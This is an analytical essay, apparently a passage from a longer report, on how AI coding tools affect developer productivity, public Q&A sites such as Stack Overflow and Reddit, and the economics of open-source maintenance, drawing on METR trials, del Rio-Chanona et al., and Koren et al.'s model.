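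The measured speed-up is probably too small, because the tasks withheld from the study are those where AI would save the most time. So METR believes that developers were faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, though it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much faster. Task times had also become harder to measure, because developers running several agents would start another task while they waited.

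The difficulty was real, but some coverage exaggerated it. For example, VibecodedThis reported in *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers* that the follow-up never took place. The same article reproduces an early 2026 METR survey in which technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times more valuable. Those estimates may be right, but the developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

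Developers can have good reason to refuse to work without an AI tool even if it doesn't save them time. Some developers in METR's first trial said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor. Volunteers who fix bugs in their spare time may care more about effort than speed, and commit counts don't measure effort. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026) raises this problem in a study of GitHub users who say they have a disability. It found no significant difference between disability groups in how much their activity changed after Copilot became free for everyone, but activity counts can't show whether the tool made coding less tiring or more accessible.

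### Why the results differ

Gains were much larger in two trials outside open source. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked recruited programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript, and those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster. For *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers a complex company task, and those with AI were about 21% faster, though the margin of error was wide.

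| Study | AI tools | People and code | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Early Copilot | Recruited programmers, one small new program | 55.8% faster |
| Paradis and colleagues | Google's own, mid-2024 | 96 Google engineers, one complex task | About 21% faster |
| Becker and colleagues | Mainly Cursor with Claude, early 2025 | 16 developers, their own mature projects | 19% slower |
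| METR | Agents, from August 2025 | 57 developers, their own projects | 18% faster (returning), 4% faster (new) |
| Song and colleagues | Copilot, 2021–22 | 7,637 projects | 5.9% more merged pull requests, 8% longer to merge |
| Daniotti and colleagues | Any, to end of 2024 | 160,097 developers | 3.6% more commits |

Better tools must explain some of this. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark that tests models on real issues from GitHub projects. The best model in the original results, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. By early 2026, Claude 4.5 solved 74.2%. METR's returning developers went from 19% slower with AI to 18% faster in less than a year, and the withheld tasks suggest that the second figure is, if anything, too low. But only some of the original group came back, so part of the difference could be due to who took part.

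Differences between the tools can't be the whole explanation, because the oldest tool in the table produced the biggest speed-up. Peng and colleagues set a self-contained task with automatic tests that the programmers could see, and the model's training data probably contained many similar web servers. The programmers didn't need to know why earlier contributors had made odd choices in the code. METR's developers had that kind of knowledge and the AI didn't, so it was being measured against people at their best.

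This may also explain why experience seems to help in one study and hurt in another. Experienced programmers can spot bad suggestions quickly, which would account for the larger gains that Daniotti and colleagues found among senior developers. But AI has less to add when a programmer already knows the project well. That suggests senior developers working on unfamiliar code should gain the most. METR's second trial doesn't fit this neatly. Its new recruits gained less than the returning developers, even though they worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones, where AI should help more. The confidence intervals are wide enough that this difference could be due to chance.

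The studies also stopped timing at different points. Peng and colleagues stopped when the program worked. Becker and colleagues included the time code authors spent responding to review but not the time reviewers spent reading. Song and colleagues measured the whole wait until a pull request was merged, and the change may spend most of that time in a queue. Suppose AI cuts an author's work on a fix from 60 minutes to 45, but the reviewer needs 20 more minutes to understand it. The author spends 25% less time on the fix, but the project spends five minutes more in total.

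The loss can be far larger. Yang, He and Zhou (2026) report in *To Ban or not to Ban?* that a member of the committee that steers Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside web browsers, submitted a 19,000-line pull request generated with Claude Code. More than 80 developers then backed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions from the project. Reading that pull request once at 500 lines an hour would take a reviewer 38 hours, which a trial that timed only its author would not count.

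## Do people still ask and answer technical questions in public?

Few people volunteer to review a stranger's pull request, which can take days, but answering a stranger's question usually takes minutes. Amateurs have long depended on people who answer questions in public, and often never had to ask one themselves. Someone stuck on an error message would paste it into a search engine and find a question that another person had posted about the same error years earlier. The question might have an answer, with a comment warning that the fix stopped working in version 3.

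Stack Overflow, which opened in 2008, is the largest site for asking and answering technical questions in public. Users vote on each other's questions and answers, and earn public reputation points from the votes they receive. A hobbyist with no qualifications could become known there by being useful, much as Lerner and Tirole thought programmers became known through open-source code. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes the usual path: a newcomer asks something simple, comes back with a harder question, and months later answers somebody else's simple one. The site has about 24 million questions and 36 million answers, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

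### How far the numbers have fallen

Anyone can query Stack Overflow's database and count the new questions. The German site for IT professionals behind KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) did so with data up to 24 October:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
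| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The recent counts are slightly unreliable, but an error of a few hundred questions is small compared with a fall of more than 100,000. In August, PPC Land counted 1,076 questions for June and 1,442 for July, whereas the October query returned 1,705 and 1,175. The database leaves out deleted questions, which could explain why July's count shrank but not why June's grew. Older months have had longer to lose questions to deletion, so the true fall is probably steeper than the table shows.

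Monthly questions had already dropped by almost half from their peak when ChatGPT was released, so the table can't show how much of the later fall ChatGPT caused.

### Estimating ChatGPT's effect

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, looked for similar sites that ChatGPT couldn't easily replace. They chose two mathematics sites, one mostly for university-level questions and one for research, because the free ChatGPT of the time was poor at mathematics. They also chose Stack Overflow's Russian version and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, because ChatGPT is officially unavailable in Russia and China, although people there can reach it through a VPN.

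The researchers counted questions and answers together on each site for every week from January 2022 to the end of May 2023, which gave them 48 weeks before ChatGPT's release and 25 after. They used the logarithms of these counts so that a 10% change weighs the same on a large site as on a small one. Their regression controlled for each site's usual level of activity and for anything that affected all the sites in the same week, such as a holiday. It then estimated how far Stack Overflow had moved away from the other sites after the release, which economists call a difference-in-differences estimate. In an invented example, if posts fell by 20% on Stack Overflow and by 5% on the other sites, the estimated effect would be a drop of about 16%.

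The estimated coefficient was −0.163, or a 15% fall (1 − e^−0.163) averaged over the six months. The effect grew as more people started using ChatGPT and levelled off at about 25% by the end of April 2023. In raw numbers, weekly posts fell from around 60,000 to 40,000 in half a year, after falling by about 7,000 a year in previous years.

The 25% fall combines questions and answers. Questions alone fell by 10% on average, a result that was only weakly significant. Experienced users cut back more on answering than on asking, possibly because they get less attention for their answers when fewer people visit.

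Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call the 25% estimate a lower bound, because some people on the comparison sites must have been using ChatGPT too. This is right only if nothing else drove people away from Stack Overflow in particular that winter. Another cause is less likely because the losses differed between programming languages. Languages with more code on GitHub, which ChatGPT had learned from, tended to lose more posts, and Python and JavaScript had some of the largest losses. General annoyance with the site should have affected all languages more evenly.

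Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) used a different method in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* and estimated a fall of about 20% within 15 weeks. There is no equally careful estimate for the years since. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues chose not to extend theirs. People in Russia and China had since gained access to good models, and the models had become much better at mathematics, so the study's comparison sites no longer showed what would have happened without AI.

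### Harder questions, and fewer of them

In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied more than two million Stack Overflow questions in 30 programming languages, from November 2020 to November 2025. To see which kinds of question had disappeared, they sorted a sample of Python questions by difficulty. Basic questions made up 33.5% of the total on average before ChatGPT and 6.7% three years after its release. Intermediate questions fell from 53.3% to 35.1%, and advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%.

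A language model sorted the questions by difficulty. Four people first labelled 324 questions by hand, and all four agreed on only 124. Han and colleagues checked the model against those 124, then used it to label 54,600 questions, 30 for each day of the study. The model was therefore tested on the questions whose difficulty was clearest, and may do worse on the rest. The published shares for the final week add up to only about 96%, so the decimal places don't mean much.

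However, a second model produced a similar pattern, and so did cyclomatic complexity, which counts the branches and loops in a piece of code and requires no judgement of difficulty. In questions across 13 languages, complexity ended up about 4.9% above its earlier trend, a much smaller change than the one in the difficulty labels. The questions have almost certainly become harder, but how much harder is less certain.

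The number of advanced questions can fall even as their share rises. Suppose a site gets 1,000 questions a week, of which 150 are advanced. If the total falls to 200 and 54% of those are advanced, the site now gets 108 advanced questions a week. Their number has fallen by more than a quarter, while their share has more than tripled. At that 54% share, the number of advanced questions would not have fallen if the total had dropped by 72% or less.

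The real total fell by much more. Applying the Python shares to the whole site gives a crude estimate of about 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022 and about 2,200 in December 2025.

In a statement defending the site, reproduced in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow: 'Reports of Our Death are Greatly Exaggerated'* (2026), Stack Overflow's head of community acknowledged that 64% of respondents to its 2026 survey visit less often for simple questions. But developers also report asking more advanced questions and coming to the site to check what an AI told them. The survey had 30,903 responses, according to Stack Overflow (2026), but people who have given up on a site rarely fill in its questionnaire. Some developers may well be asking harder questions than before, but far fewer seem to be asking questions at all.

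Han and colleagues also found that easy questions declined mostly in popular subjects, where the models had plenty of text to learn from, and that obscure subjects came to make up a larger share of questions. A hobbyist working in an unusual language is therefore somewhat more likely than a Python beginner to find other people still asking, although the number of questions fell in all 30 languages.

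The earlier study found almost no change in the votes that posts received, and concluded that ChatGPT wasn't just replacing poor or beginner-level posts. Both results can be right, since votes don't measure difficulty and six months of an early chatbot may not have been long enough for the shift to appear.

### Who stopped posting

Researchers disagree about whether Stack Overflow and its sister sites are losing newcomers or experts. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimate that, relative to the comparison sites, posts fell by only about 8% among first-time users, a little over 20% among people with one to 100 earlier posts, and about 15% among those with more than 100. Burtch and colleagues, however, found a sharp drop among new users.

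SmarterArticles reports research by Junlei Du and colleagues on seven sites in the Stack Exchange network, which includes Stack Overflow. On the sites whose subjects suit chatbots best, the proportion of newcomers still taking part a year later nearly halved after ChatGPT's release, while committed regulars barely changed. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months. But according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026), users with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate.

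The findings about newcomers can be reconciled, because a site can keep receiving first questions while fewer of the people who ask them stay. It is harder to reconcile Du's finding that regulars stayed loyal with Ching's finding that experts left. The results may differ because Du looked at several communities and Ching at one.

### Why Reddit looks different

On Reddit, which is divided into communities by subject, people kept asking questions after ChatGPT's release. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, counted monthly posts in 26 communities where people ask for facts or instructions, such as r/legaladvice, r/techsupport and r/learnpython. They compared these with 90 hobby communities of similar size, such as r/knitting, r/3Dprinting and r/woodworking, where most posts are projects, photos and chat that a chatbot can't easily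 replace. Any change across all of Reddit should have affected both groups.

The study compared December 2022 to May 2023 with the same six months a year earlier, because posting varies with the season. Posts in the informational communities rose by 5.1% relative to the controls, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 3.4% to a rise of about 14%. The rise could be chance, but a decline of more than 3.4% is unlikely.

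They then repeated the calculation for 66 earlier dates, as if ChatGPT had come out on each of them. A sound method should find almost no effect on those dates, and for the informational communities the average was close to zero. In communities such as r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask things out of curiosity, posts fell by 18.3% relative to the controls after ChatGPT's release. But they had been falling by about 18% a year since long before the release, so the drop is weak evidence that ChatGPT had an effect.

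Ibrahim and Zaki think this kind of drift explains why earlier Reddit studies found a decline. Gao and Hahn, for example, found a fall equivalent to 8.3% in 17 advice communities, but they compared those communities with themselves a year earlier, so any decline already under way would have counted as an effect of ChatGPT.

Drift could also hide a real fall. At the most extreme of the 66 dates, the informational communities gained about 10% relative to the controls for no known reason. If a gain that large had coincided with ChatGPT's release, the true effect of the release would have been a fall of about 4%, still much smaller than Stack Overflow's 25%.

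Subject matter may account for part of the gap between the two sites. Only three of the 26 informational communities are specifically about programming, and the average could hide a steep fall in those three. But Burtch and colleagues found no decline in Reddit's developer communities either, so subject matter can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that people go to Reddit partly for social contact. Ibrahim and Zaki add that Stack Overflow has stricter rules, so someone unsure whether a question is acceptable there may take it to a chatbot.

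The Reddit result also covers only the first six months, when fewer people used ChatGPT. In a longer comparison, with 2024 and 2025 as the later years, posts in the informational communities rose by 24% relative to the controls. Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit in early 2024, and more visitors from search could explain much of the increase.

### Are people still writing the answers?

If chatbots now write some of the posts, a steady total could hide a fall in human ones. Ibrahim and Zaki ran 274,411 Reddit posts through software that estimates how machine-like a text is. The share of AI-written posts rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in the informational communities than in the hobby ones. That difference would have had to be about 5.1 points to hide a fall of 8.3%. This is above their central estimates but within the margin of error of some. They found no extra AI text among the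 replies, but their detectors barely recognised replies from two of the four models they tested, so their evidence is stronger for questions than for answers.

Five days after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow banned its answers. According to *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026), the moderators did so because the answers read well, were often wrong and arrived faster than volunteers could check them. Many other Stack Exchange sites announced similar rules.

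Liu looked for signs of AI in 3.8 million answers on 170 of those other sites by tracking 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "furthermore". By the second quarter of 2023, the share of answers containing such words was about 14% above its earlier trend. The largest rise among 1,000 lists of equally common ordinary words was about 7%. These figures show that the way people write answers changed, but they don't measure what proportion of answers a chatbot wrote.

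Use of the listed words rose by about 29% relative to ordinary words on the third of sites where people had revised the fewest answers before ChatGPT, but didn't rise on the third where they had revised the most. Only revisions people made to their own answers were linked to this difference. People who revise their own answers may be less inclined to paste in a chatbot's text, but Liu had no record of who used a chatbot and couldn't test this.

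### Other reasons for the decline

Stack Overflow had a reputation for being unkind to beginners well before ChatGPT. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, which found that 49% met obstacles such as being closed, ignored or downvoted without explanation. People could also get answers elsewhere. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* (2025) points to video answers and to the many programming communities that moved to the chat services Discord and Telegram from about 2020. As Stack Overflow's archive grew, more people must also have found their question already answered.

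These causes can explain a decline, but not one this steep. The site received 1,855,259 questions in 2020 and 1,336,266 in 2022, a loss of about 260,000 a year. At that rate it would have received roughly 560,000 in 2025, but it received 108,981, about 80% fewer. Han and colleagues modelled the trend in 30 languages more carefully and also found a shortfall of about 80%.

The company caused some disruption when it told moderators in May 2023 to stop relying on AI detectors. Moderators went on strike from June to August over its policy on AI-generated content. In *Questions Humans Still Ask*, the writer Dror Poleg lists the strike and later policy changes among the reasons not to attribute everything after 2022 to AI. But the strike came after the period that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues studied, so it can't explain the 25% drop they found.

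Part of the later collapse may have been self-reinforcing, since people stop asking questions on a site when fewer people are there to answer. If so, AI started the steep part of the decline but did not directly cause all of the drop in questions that followed.

If Stack Overflow's manners were the main problem, its users might have asked for help in public somewhere else. *Coding Alone?* (Jiang, 2026) examines public exchanges on GitHub for about 38,000 freelance developers between 2019 and 2025. Before AI tools spread, a developer who produced more code in a given quarter usually also reviewed and commented more on other people's work. That link weakened by about 44% after mid-2022, most of all for questions and troubleshooting. Among 237 developers who also answered a survey, the change coincided with when each said they started using AI.

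This is consistent with people moving from public to private help, but it doesn't prove that they did. The link would also weaken if AI let people produce more code while asking as many questions as before. Freelancers are mostly professionals, so hobbyists may behave differently.

### What people no longer write down

For one person with one problem, a chatbot is usually better than a public forum. It replies within seconds and never closes the question as a duplicate. But the next person with that problem is worse off, because others can't check the date of a solution in a private chat, see a comment that it fails on newer versions, or follow a link to it. Economists call the public archive a public good, since anyone can use it without leaving less for others. Open-source projects may also lose income when users stop contacting them publicly.

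The next person can also ask a chatbot and may never need the archive, but chatbots learned much of their programming from public questions and answers. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues worry that future models will have less human writing to learn from, and that the companies with the most popular chatbots will keep users' questions and corrections to themselves. So far the shortage hasn't held models back much. They got much better at fixing real GitHub issues in the same years that public questions fell sharply. Models can read documentation and run code, so they need other people's answers less than they did.

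Chatbots work less well for problems that nobody has documented. Suppose the data sheet for a cheap sensor gives the wrong voltage, and a hobbyist discovers this by burning out two sensors. If the hobbyist tells only a chatbot and doesn't post about it publicly, the next buyer may make the same mistake. KIberblick describes the same difficulty with new software frameworks and versions, and leaves open whether documentation and code alone can fill the gap.

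Most of the easy questions that have disappeared were on subjects Stack Overflow already covers well, such as Python loops, so their loss removes little information. But beginners could also answer those questions, and Han and colleagues suggest that this way into the field may be closing. If basic questions still made up 6.7% of the total in September 2026, Stack Overflow as a whole received about 65 of them that month.

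## Can AI use cut the rewards that keep open-source projects going?

In January 2026 Adam Wathan laid off three of the four engineers at Tailwind Labs, the company behind Tailwind CSS, a free, open-source framework for styling web pages. The framework was more popular than ever, but traffic to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023, and revenue was down by close to 80%, according to comments by Wathan that Willison reposted. The company sold website templates and ready-made page components, which people found out about only through the documentation.

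A developer who asks an AI for a web page may get one that uses Tailwind and never open the documentation. Wathan had put off a contributor's proposal to publish the documentation in a form suited to language models, because it would send even fewer people to the website. According to The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning*, the company was left with three owners, one engineer and a part-time employee.

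Lost visits can't explain the whole fall in revenue. Traffic fell to 60% of its old level but revenue fell to 20%, so each visit was bringing in about a third of what it used to. Some visitors probably had an AI write a component instead of buying one. In *What happens when AI starts competing with your open source business?*, an episode of the podcast Startups for the Rest of Us, Wathan called AI a major cause but not the only one. Customers paid once, so the company always needed new ones, and by 2023 most web developers had already heard of Tailwind. Free rivals had also appeared. Revenue fell by about $15,000 a month, slowly enough that Wathan kept assuming it had hit bottom. Then he plotted the trend and saw that the company would be unable to pay its staff within six or seven months.

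The publicity brought in sponsors, who soon covered all the company's expenses. Wathan also started work on ui.sh, a subscription product to help AI tools design better pages. In September, Wathan (2026) announced in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* that the e-commerce company was taking over the team. The framework, which people and their software now install more than 110 million times a week, keeps its permissive licence and its maintainers. The business that used to pay for it no longer accepts new customers, though existing ones keep their access to the paid products, including ui.sh.

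### How the model works

Koren and colleagues built an economic model of what would happen if all of open source depended on its users the way Tailwind did.

A user starts by choosing a package, a piece of reusable code. Better packages attract more users, but tastes differ, so the best one doesn't get everybody. The user then decides how to use it. Direct use means reading the documentation, visiting the project's website and perhaps noticing that the developer sells something. The alternative is to have an AI do the work with the package, and the model calls the share of users who choose this v. It depends on how productive AI-mediated use is compared with direct use (ζ) and on how readily people switch between the two (θ):

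v = ζ^θ / (1 + ζ^θ)

If AI and direct use are equally productive, ζ is 1 and half of users go through an AI. If θ is 3 and AI is 33% more productive than direct use, 70% of users go through an AI.

Developers have to build a project before they learn how good it is. Most projects turn out mediocre and a few turn out excellent. Each developer then decides whether to share the result. Sharing takes work on packaging, documentation and maintenance, but it brings a reward for every user. Koren and colleagues count reputation and job offers as rewards, as well as sales. Only projects above a certain quality attract enough users to be worth sharing. People keep starting projects until the expected reward just makes up for the work of building one.

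Developers also build new software from existing software, so every good package that someone shares makes the next project easier to build. This feedback speeds up growth when rewards are rising and decline when they are falling.

Koren and colleagues took the model's main numbers from other research:

| Parameter | Value | What it measures | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 1/3 | Existing software's share of the inputs to new software | Studies of production in technology firms |
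| γ | 3 | How evenly quality is spread (a low value means a few projects dominate) | Stars on GitHub projects |
| σ | 1.5 | How readily users switch between packages | Demand for games consoles |
| θ | 3 | How readily users switch between direct and AI-mediated use | Trials of AI coding tools |

They also try a θ of 4, which makes little difference.

### What it predicts

In the short run, developers build with AI but their users still deal with projects directly, so the reward per user stays the same. In the long run, a share v of users also go through AI. These users bring the developer nothing, so the reward per user falls to 1 − v of its old level.

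The formulas below give each result as a multiple of its level before AI, with η = 1 − β/γ and d = 1/σ − 1/θ. User welfare means how much users benefit from the available packages, which depends on the packages' quality, variety and ease of use. The percentages assume v = 0.7, the value Koren and colleagues use as their example.

| | Short run | v = 0.7 | Long run | v = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
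| Developers who enter | (1 − v)^(−β/(θη)) | 116% | (1 − v)^(1 + βd/η) | 26% |
| Packages shared | 1 | 100% | 1 − v | 30% |
| Average quality of shared packages | (1 − v)^(−β/(θγη)) | 105% | (1 − v)^(βd/(γη)) | 95% |
| User welfare | (1 − v)^(−β/(θγη)) | 105% | (1 − v)^(d + βd/(γη)) | 64% |

In the model's short run, building software becomes easier, so 16% more developers enter. The number of shared packages doesn't change, because the newcomers compete for the same users and a project has to be better to be worth sharing. The extra projects stay on their developers' computers or sit unused in public repositories. This result fits the growth in personal tools quite well.

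In the long run about three quarters of the developers disappear. The average quality of shared projects falls only slightly, because the developers who remain still share only their better ones. Users lose out mainly because they have far fewer projects to choose from. The loss of variety alone would cut their welfare to 45% of its old level. The convenience of AI multiplies that by about 1.5, and the small drop in quality leaves welfare at 64% of its old level.

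### How far the reward can fall

For entry to hold at its old level, the reward per user must stay above (1 − v)^ω of what it was, where

ω = (1/θ) / (1/β + 1/σ − 1/γ)

With the values above, ω is 0.1. At v = 0.7 the minimum is 0.3^0.1, or about 89%, so the reward can fall by only 11%.

The limit is this tight because developers gain much less from cheaper building than they lose from a lower reward. When 70% of users go through an AI, packages become about 49% more useful, including to the developers who build on them. But existing software makes up only a third of what goes into new software, so the cost of building falls by only about 12%, which raises entry by 16%. Each 1% cut in the reward lowers entry by about 1.25%. The effect is larger than 1% because the developers who leave would also have made packages for others to build on. An 11% cut in the reward would cancel the whole gain,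 and in the model the long-run reward falls by 70%.

The 11% limit applies to the number of developers. In the same formulas, user welfare stays at or above its old level until the reward has fallen by about 45%. At that point there are 45% fewer shared packages, but the convenience of AI makes up for the loss to users. Projects that lose income may still be worse off, but the model's results are much less alarming than the paper's title.

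### Where the assumptions matter

The 70% fall in reward comes from assuming that developers earn only from direct users. In a more general version by Koren and colleagues, a share α of the reward comes from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants or company contracts. AI-mediated users contribute to the rest at a discount ρ, where a ρ of 1 means they contribute nothing. The reward is then 1 − (1 − α)ρv of its old level. To keep entry steady at v = 0.7, either 84% of the reward must come from those independent sources, or each AI-mediated user must bring in 84% of what a direct user does.

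Koren and colleagues think that company and foundation money falls well short of 84% in many parts of open source. They are probably right, but the true figure is also well above zero. Employers paid about 40% of Lakhani and Wolf's developers, and an employer who needs the code will keep paying for it whether or not users read the documentation. If half of the reward is independent of use and AI-mediated users contribute nothing to the other half, then at v = 0.7 the reward and the number of shared packages both fall by 35%. Entry falls by about a third, but user welfare rises by about 14%. So whether users gain or lose depends mostly on α, which nobody has measured for open source as a whole.

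Koren and colleagues more or less admit that their value of σ, which measures how readily people switch between open-source packages, is a guess. No one has estimated it, so they borrowed a figure from a study of how the variety of video games affected console sales between 1994 and 2002. They treat 1.5 as an upper limit, because packages are probably harder to swap than games. If σ is 1.2, long-run user welfare falls to about 50% of its old level instead of 64%. (This keeps γ at twice σ, as the data on GitHub stars imply.) But many packages do nearly the same job, and two libraries for handling dates may be easier to swap than two games. With a σ of 2.5, welfare falls only to about 92%. The number of shared packages falls to 30% of its old level in every case.

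The model strangely leaves out people who share code because they enjoy it, even though enjoyment easily outranked reputation in Lakhani and Wolf's survey. A hobbyist who writes a library for fun, or to solve their own problem, gets most of the benefit before anyone else uses it. If they also enjoy sharing it enough to justify the effort, their decision to share doesn't depend on how many of their users go through an AI.

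The model could therefore be roughly right about companies like Tailwind Labs but badly wrong about hobbyists. Hobbyists can still lose motivation for reasons other than money, though. Willison quotes a programmer who had used AI to port an HTML parser, a program that reads web pages, to the language OCaml. The programmer hesitated to publish it because good parsers already existed and a generated one might drive away their maintainers.

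The forecast is also too pessimistic because the model assumes that AI makes existing packages easier to use but doesn't reduce the labour of writing new code. Coding agents do reduce that labour. If they cut it to about a sixth, entry and user welfare would both return to their old levels under the model's formulas, even with the reward down by 70%. There would still be only 30% as many shared packages, but they would be much better.

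A sixfold saving is believable for a first version. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) describes the Craft suite, 12 open-source applications that imitate products such as Photoshop and Excel. The suite grew to 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days of public development, with AI credited on at least 61% of the commits. The median application is rated 50% ready for real work in the project's own roadmaps. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer tool cURL, argues in *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party* that the hard part of any project has always been maintaining the code for years, not writing it the first time. He thinks AI is much better at finding problems than at fixing them. If he is right, agents save much less over the life of a project than at the start.

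### What has happened so far

The number of packages that developers publish has gone up. Malo and colleagues counted new ones on four registries, including PyPI for the language Python and crates.io for Rust:

| Average yearly growth in new packages | Before ChatGPT | December 2022 to January 2025 | From February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 26% | 1% | 23% |
| crates.io | 39% | 19% | 123% |

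Growth also sped up on the other two registries, and among PyPI projects with a second release within 90 days, a requirement that should exclude many throwaway projects. Malo and colleagues don't claim that agents caused this, since spam and changes in the registries' rules could also have contributed, and the best-fitting date for the change differs between registries.

These counts seem to conflict with the model, in which the number of shared packages stays flat in the short run and then falls. AI may have made sharing easier, because an agent can write the documentation and prepare the release. In the model, the number of shared packages is proportional to the reward for sharing divided by the effort it takes, so halving that effort would double the number. Many of the new packages may also have no users. Malo and colleagues cite earlier research that found more new applications in software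 marketplaces but no matching rise in total use. The long-run fall may also still be to come. The model's formulas compare conditions before and after the change without giving dates, so rising counts in 2026 can't refute them.

In a small sample of open-source alternatives to commercial products, Malo and colleagues found that projects started before ChatGPT had a median of 167 contributors, while newer ones had a median of 4. The older projects have had years longer to attract people, so this is weak evidence that the newer ones will struggle to find help.

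Koren and colleagues tested the model's mechanism most directly in an experiment with six coding models. According to *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party*, packages that the models often recommended saw large increases in downloads, but not in the engagement that usually sustains maintainers. This extends the pattern Wathan described at Tailwind to many more projects. However, downloads are a poor count of users, because an agent that starts each task on a clean machine downloads the same packages every time, so one person can account for hundreds of downloads. If most of the increase came from repeat downloads, the number of users may not have grown much, and there would be little reason to expect more bug reports.

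The model assumes that users choose packages and favour quality, but in practice an AI agent often chooses for them, and it may favour whatever was common in its training data. On the forum Tildes, one reader discussing the article asked whether the creator of Vue, a framework that began as a small project, could still make a living from donations if AI kept recommending its larger rival React. Hobby projects usually start out unknown, so this bias could hurt them more than the loss of visits to their websites.

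Most commentators on the paper accepted the concern but debated how large the effect would be. Hackaday, a site for people who build electronics and software, thought the concern was justified but the scale unclear, and expected JavaScript, Python and web projects to be affected first. In *Vibe Coding Is Killing Open Source Software, Researchers Argue*, 404 Media asked who would produce the next Linux if the maintainers of small projects gave up.

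The developer Hayden Bleasel disagrees with much of this. In *The value of open source* (2026), he argues that open-source code was always free to copy, so its value must have come from other things. He lists the trust people get from being able to read the code, the ability to fix it, the community, the convenience of a hosted version, and the maintainers' years of work on the problem. Most of these don't depend on visits to a documentation page, but the community probably does, and it matters most in the model. Bleasel also thinks the worry applies mainly to people who share code to build a company, not to those who do it for love.

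Slashdot's *How Will AI Affect Open Source Development?* (2026) cites Linux Foundation research in which 72% of commercial open-source companies reported a net positive effect from AI. These companies are the closest match in open source to the developers in the model, so the result counts against the model. But companies that had already shut down could not respond, and a company can benefit from using AI in its own programming while its community shrinks.

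### Paying maintainers another way

Koren and colleagues estimate that users get about 1,000 times as much value from open-source software as developers spend on making it. A tiny fraction of that value would cover the cost of development, but someone would have to collect the money.

Their main proposal is for AI companies to pay maintainers according to use, much as Spotify pays musicians. A coding assistant already has a record of the packages it loads, so counting them would cost little. The hard part, according to SlashGear's *Looks Like Vibe Coding Is Just As Problematic As Everyone Thought*, is getting the AI companies to agree. Koren's argument to them is that "If OSS collapses, vibe coding will go down with it." That may be true of the industry, but each company would do best if its rivals paid and it didn't, and open-source licences already let all of them use the code for free.

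A scheme like this would also do little for hobbyists. If the companies shared out $100 million a year in proportion to downloads, a package that received one in every million downloads would earn $100 a year. Someone would also have to check the counts for fake downloads, since anyone can publish a package and have an agent download it all day.

Koren and colleagues cite a 2024 survey estimating that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as employees' time. They want more of this support and more grants from foundations and governments. But companies pay for the software they depend on and know about. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, reports a warning in a publication of the ACM, a professional computing society, that AI tools are making more work for maintainers while many projects have no reliable funding.

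Sponsorship rescued Tailwind, but only after the layoffs made the news. Wathan had struggled to find sponsors before then, and he thinks some companies signed up partly because it made them look good. He had been reluctant to run the project on what felt like donations, but came to see sponsorship as something like insurance for companies that rely on the framework. Shopify's takeover is a similar kind of insurance, and it makes Tailwind's income depend on one company's priorities rather than on visits to its documentation. A project with a few hundred users can't count on sponsors or a takeover.

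AI companies have offered maintainers free tools. In February 2026, according to Willison, Anthropic offered them six months of its $200-a-month Claude plan. Maintainers qualified if their project had at least 5,000 stars on GitHub or a million monthly downloads from npm, the JavaScript registry, and others could apply if a lot of software depended on theirs. The company capped the offer at 10,000 people, so it was worth at most $12 million at list price. A free assistant makes code easier to write but does not replace a lost reward, and after six months the maintainer has to start paying or give it up. In *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party*, Rich Harris, who created the web framework Svelte, objects to paying rent to a Silicon Valley company to write software. Programming used to require only free tools, and Harris valued that anyone could do it without permission.

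### Rewrites and crawlers

Some developers want people who build on their code to share their own code in return, which is the point of the Free Software Foundation's licence. The AGPL, a stricter version, extends these terms to software that people use over a network. But copyright protects a program's text and not what the program does, so a company could always escape the terms by writing an equivalent from scratch, ideally in a "clean room", where the programmers have never seen the original. This was usually too expensive. Now an agent can do much of the work, using the project's public tests to check the result, though it isn't clear whether a rewrite counts as clean-room if the model may have learned from the original code. In *AI and AGPL licensing* (2026), a developer who had used coding agents seriously for two months describes growing doubts about long-held beliefs on open-source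 licensing. Bleasel recounts that the company behind tldraw, a drawing tool, suggested hiding its tests so that nobody could rebuild the tool from them. Its founder later said this was mostly a joke, but the scheduling company Cal.com did close its source in April 2026. Rewrites matter much less for permissively licensed code, because competitors could already copy it. Some people who make AI rewrites still try to be fair to the original. For example, the programmer who ported the HTML parser to OCaml put its author's name on the licence beside their own.

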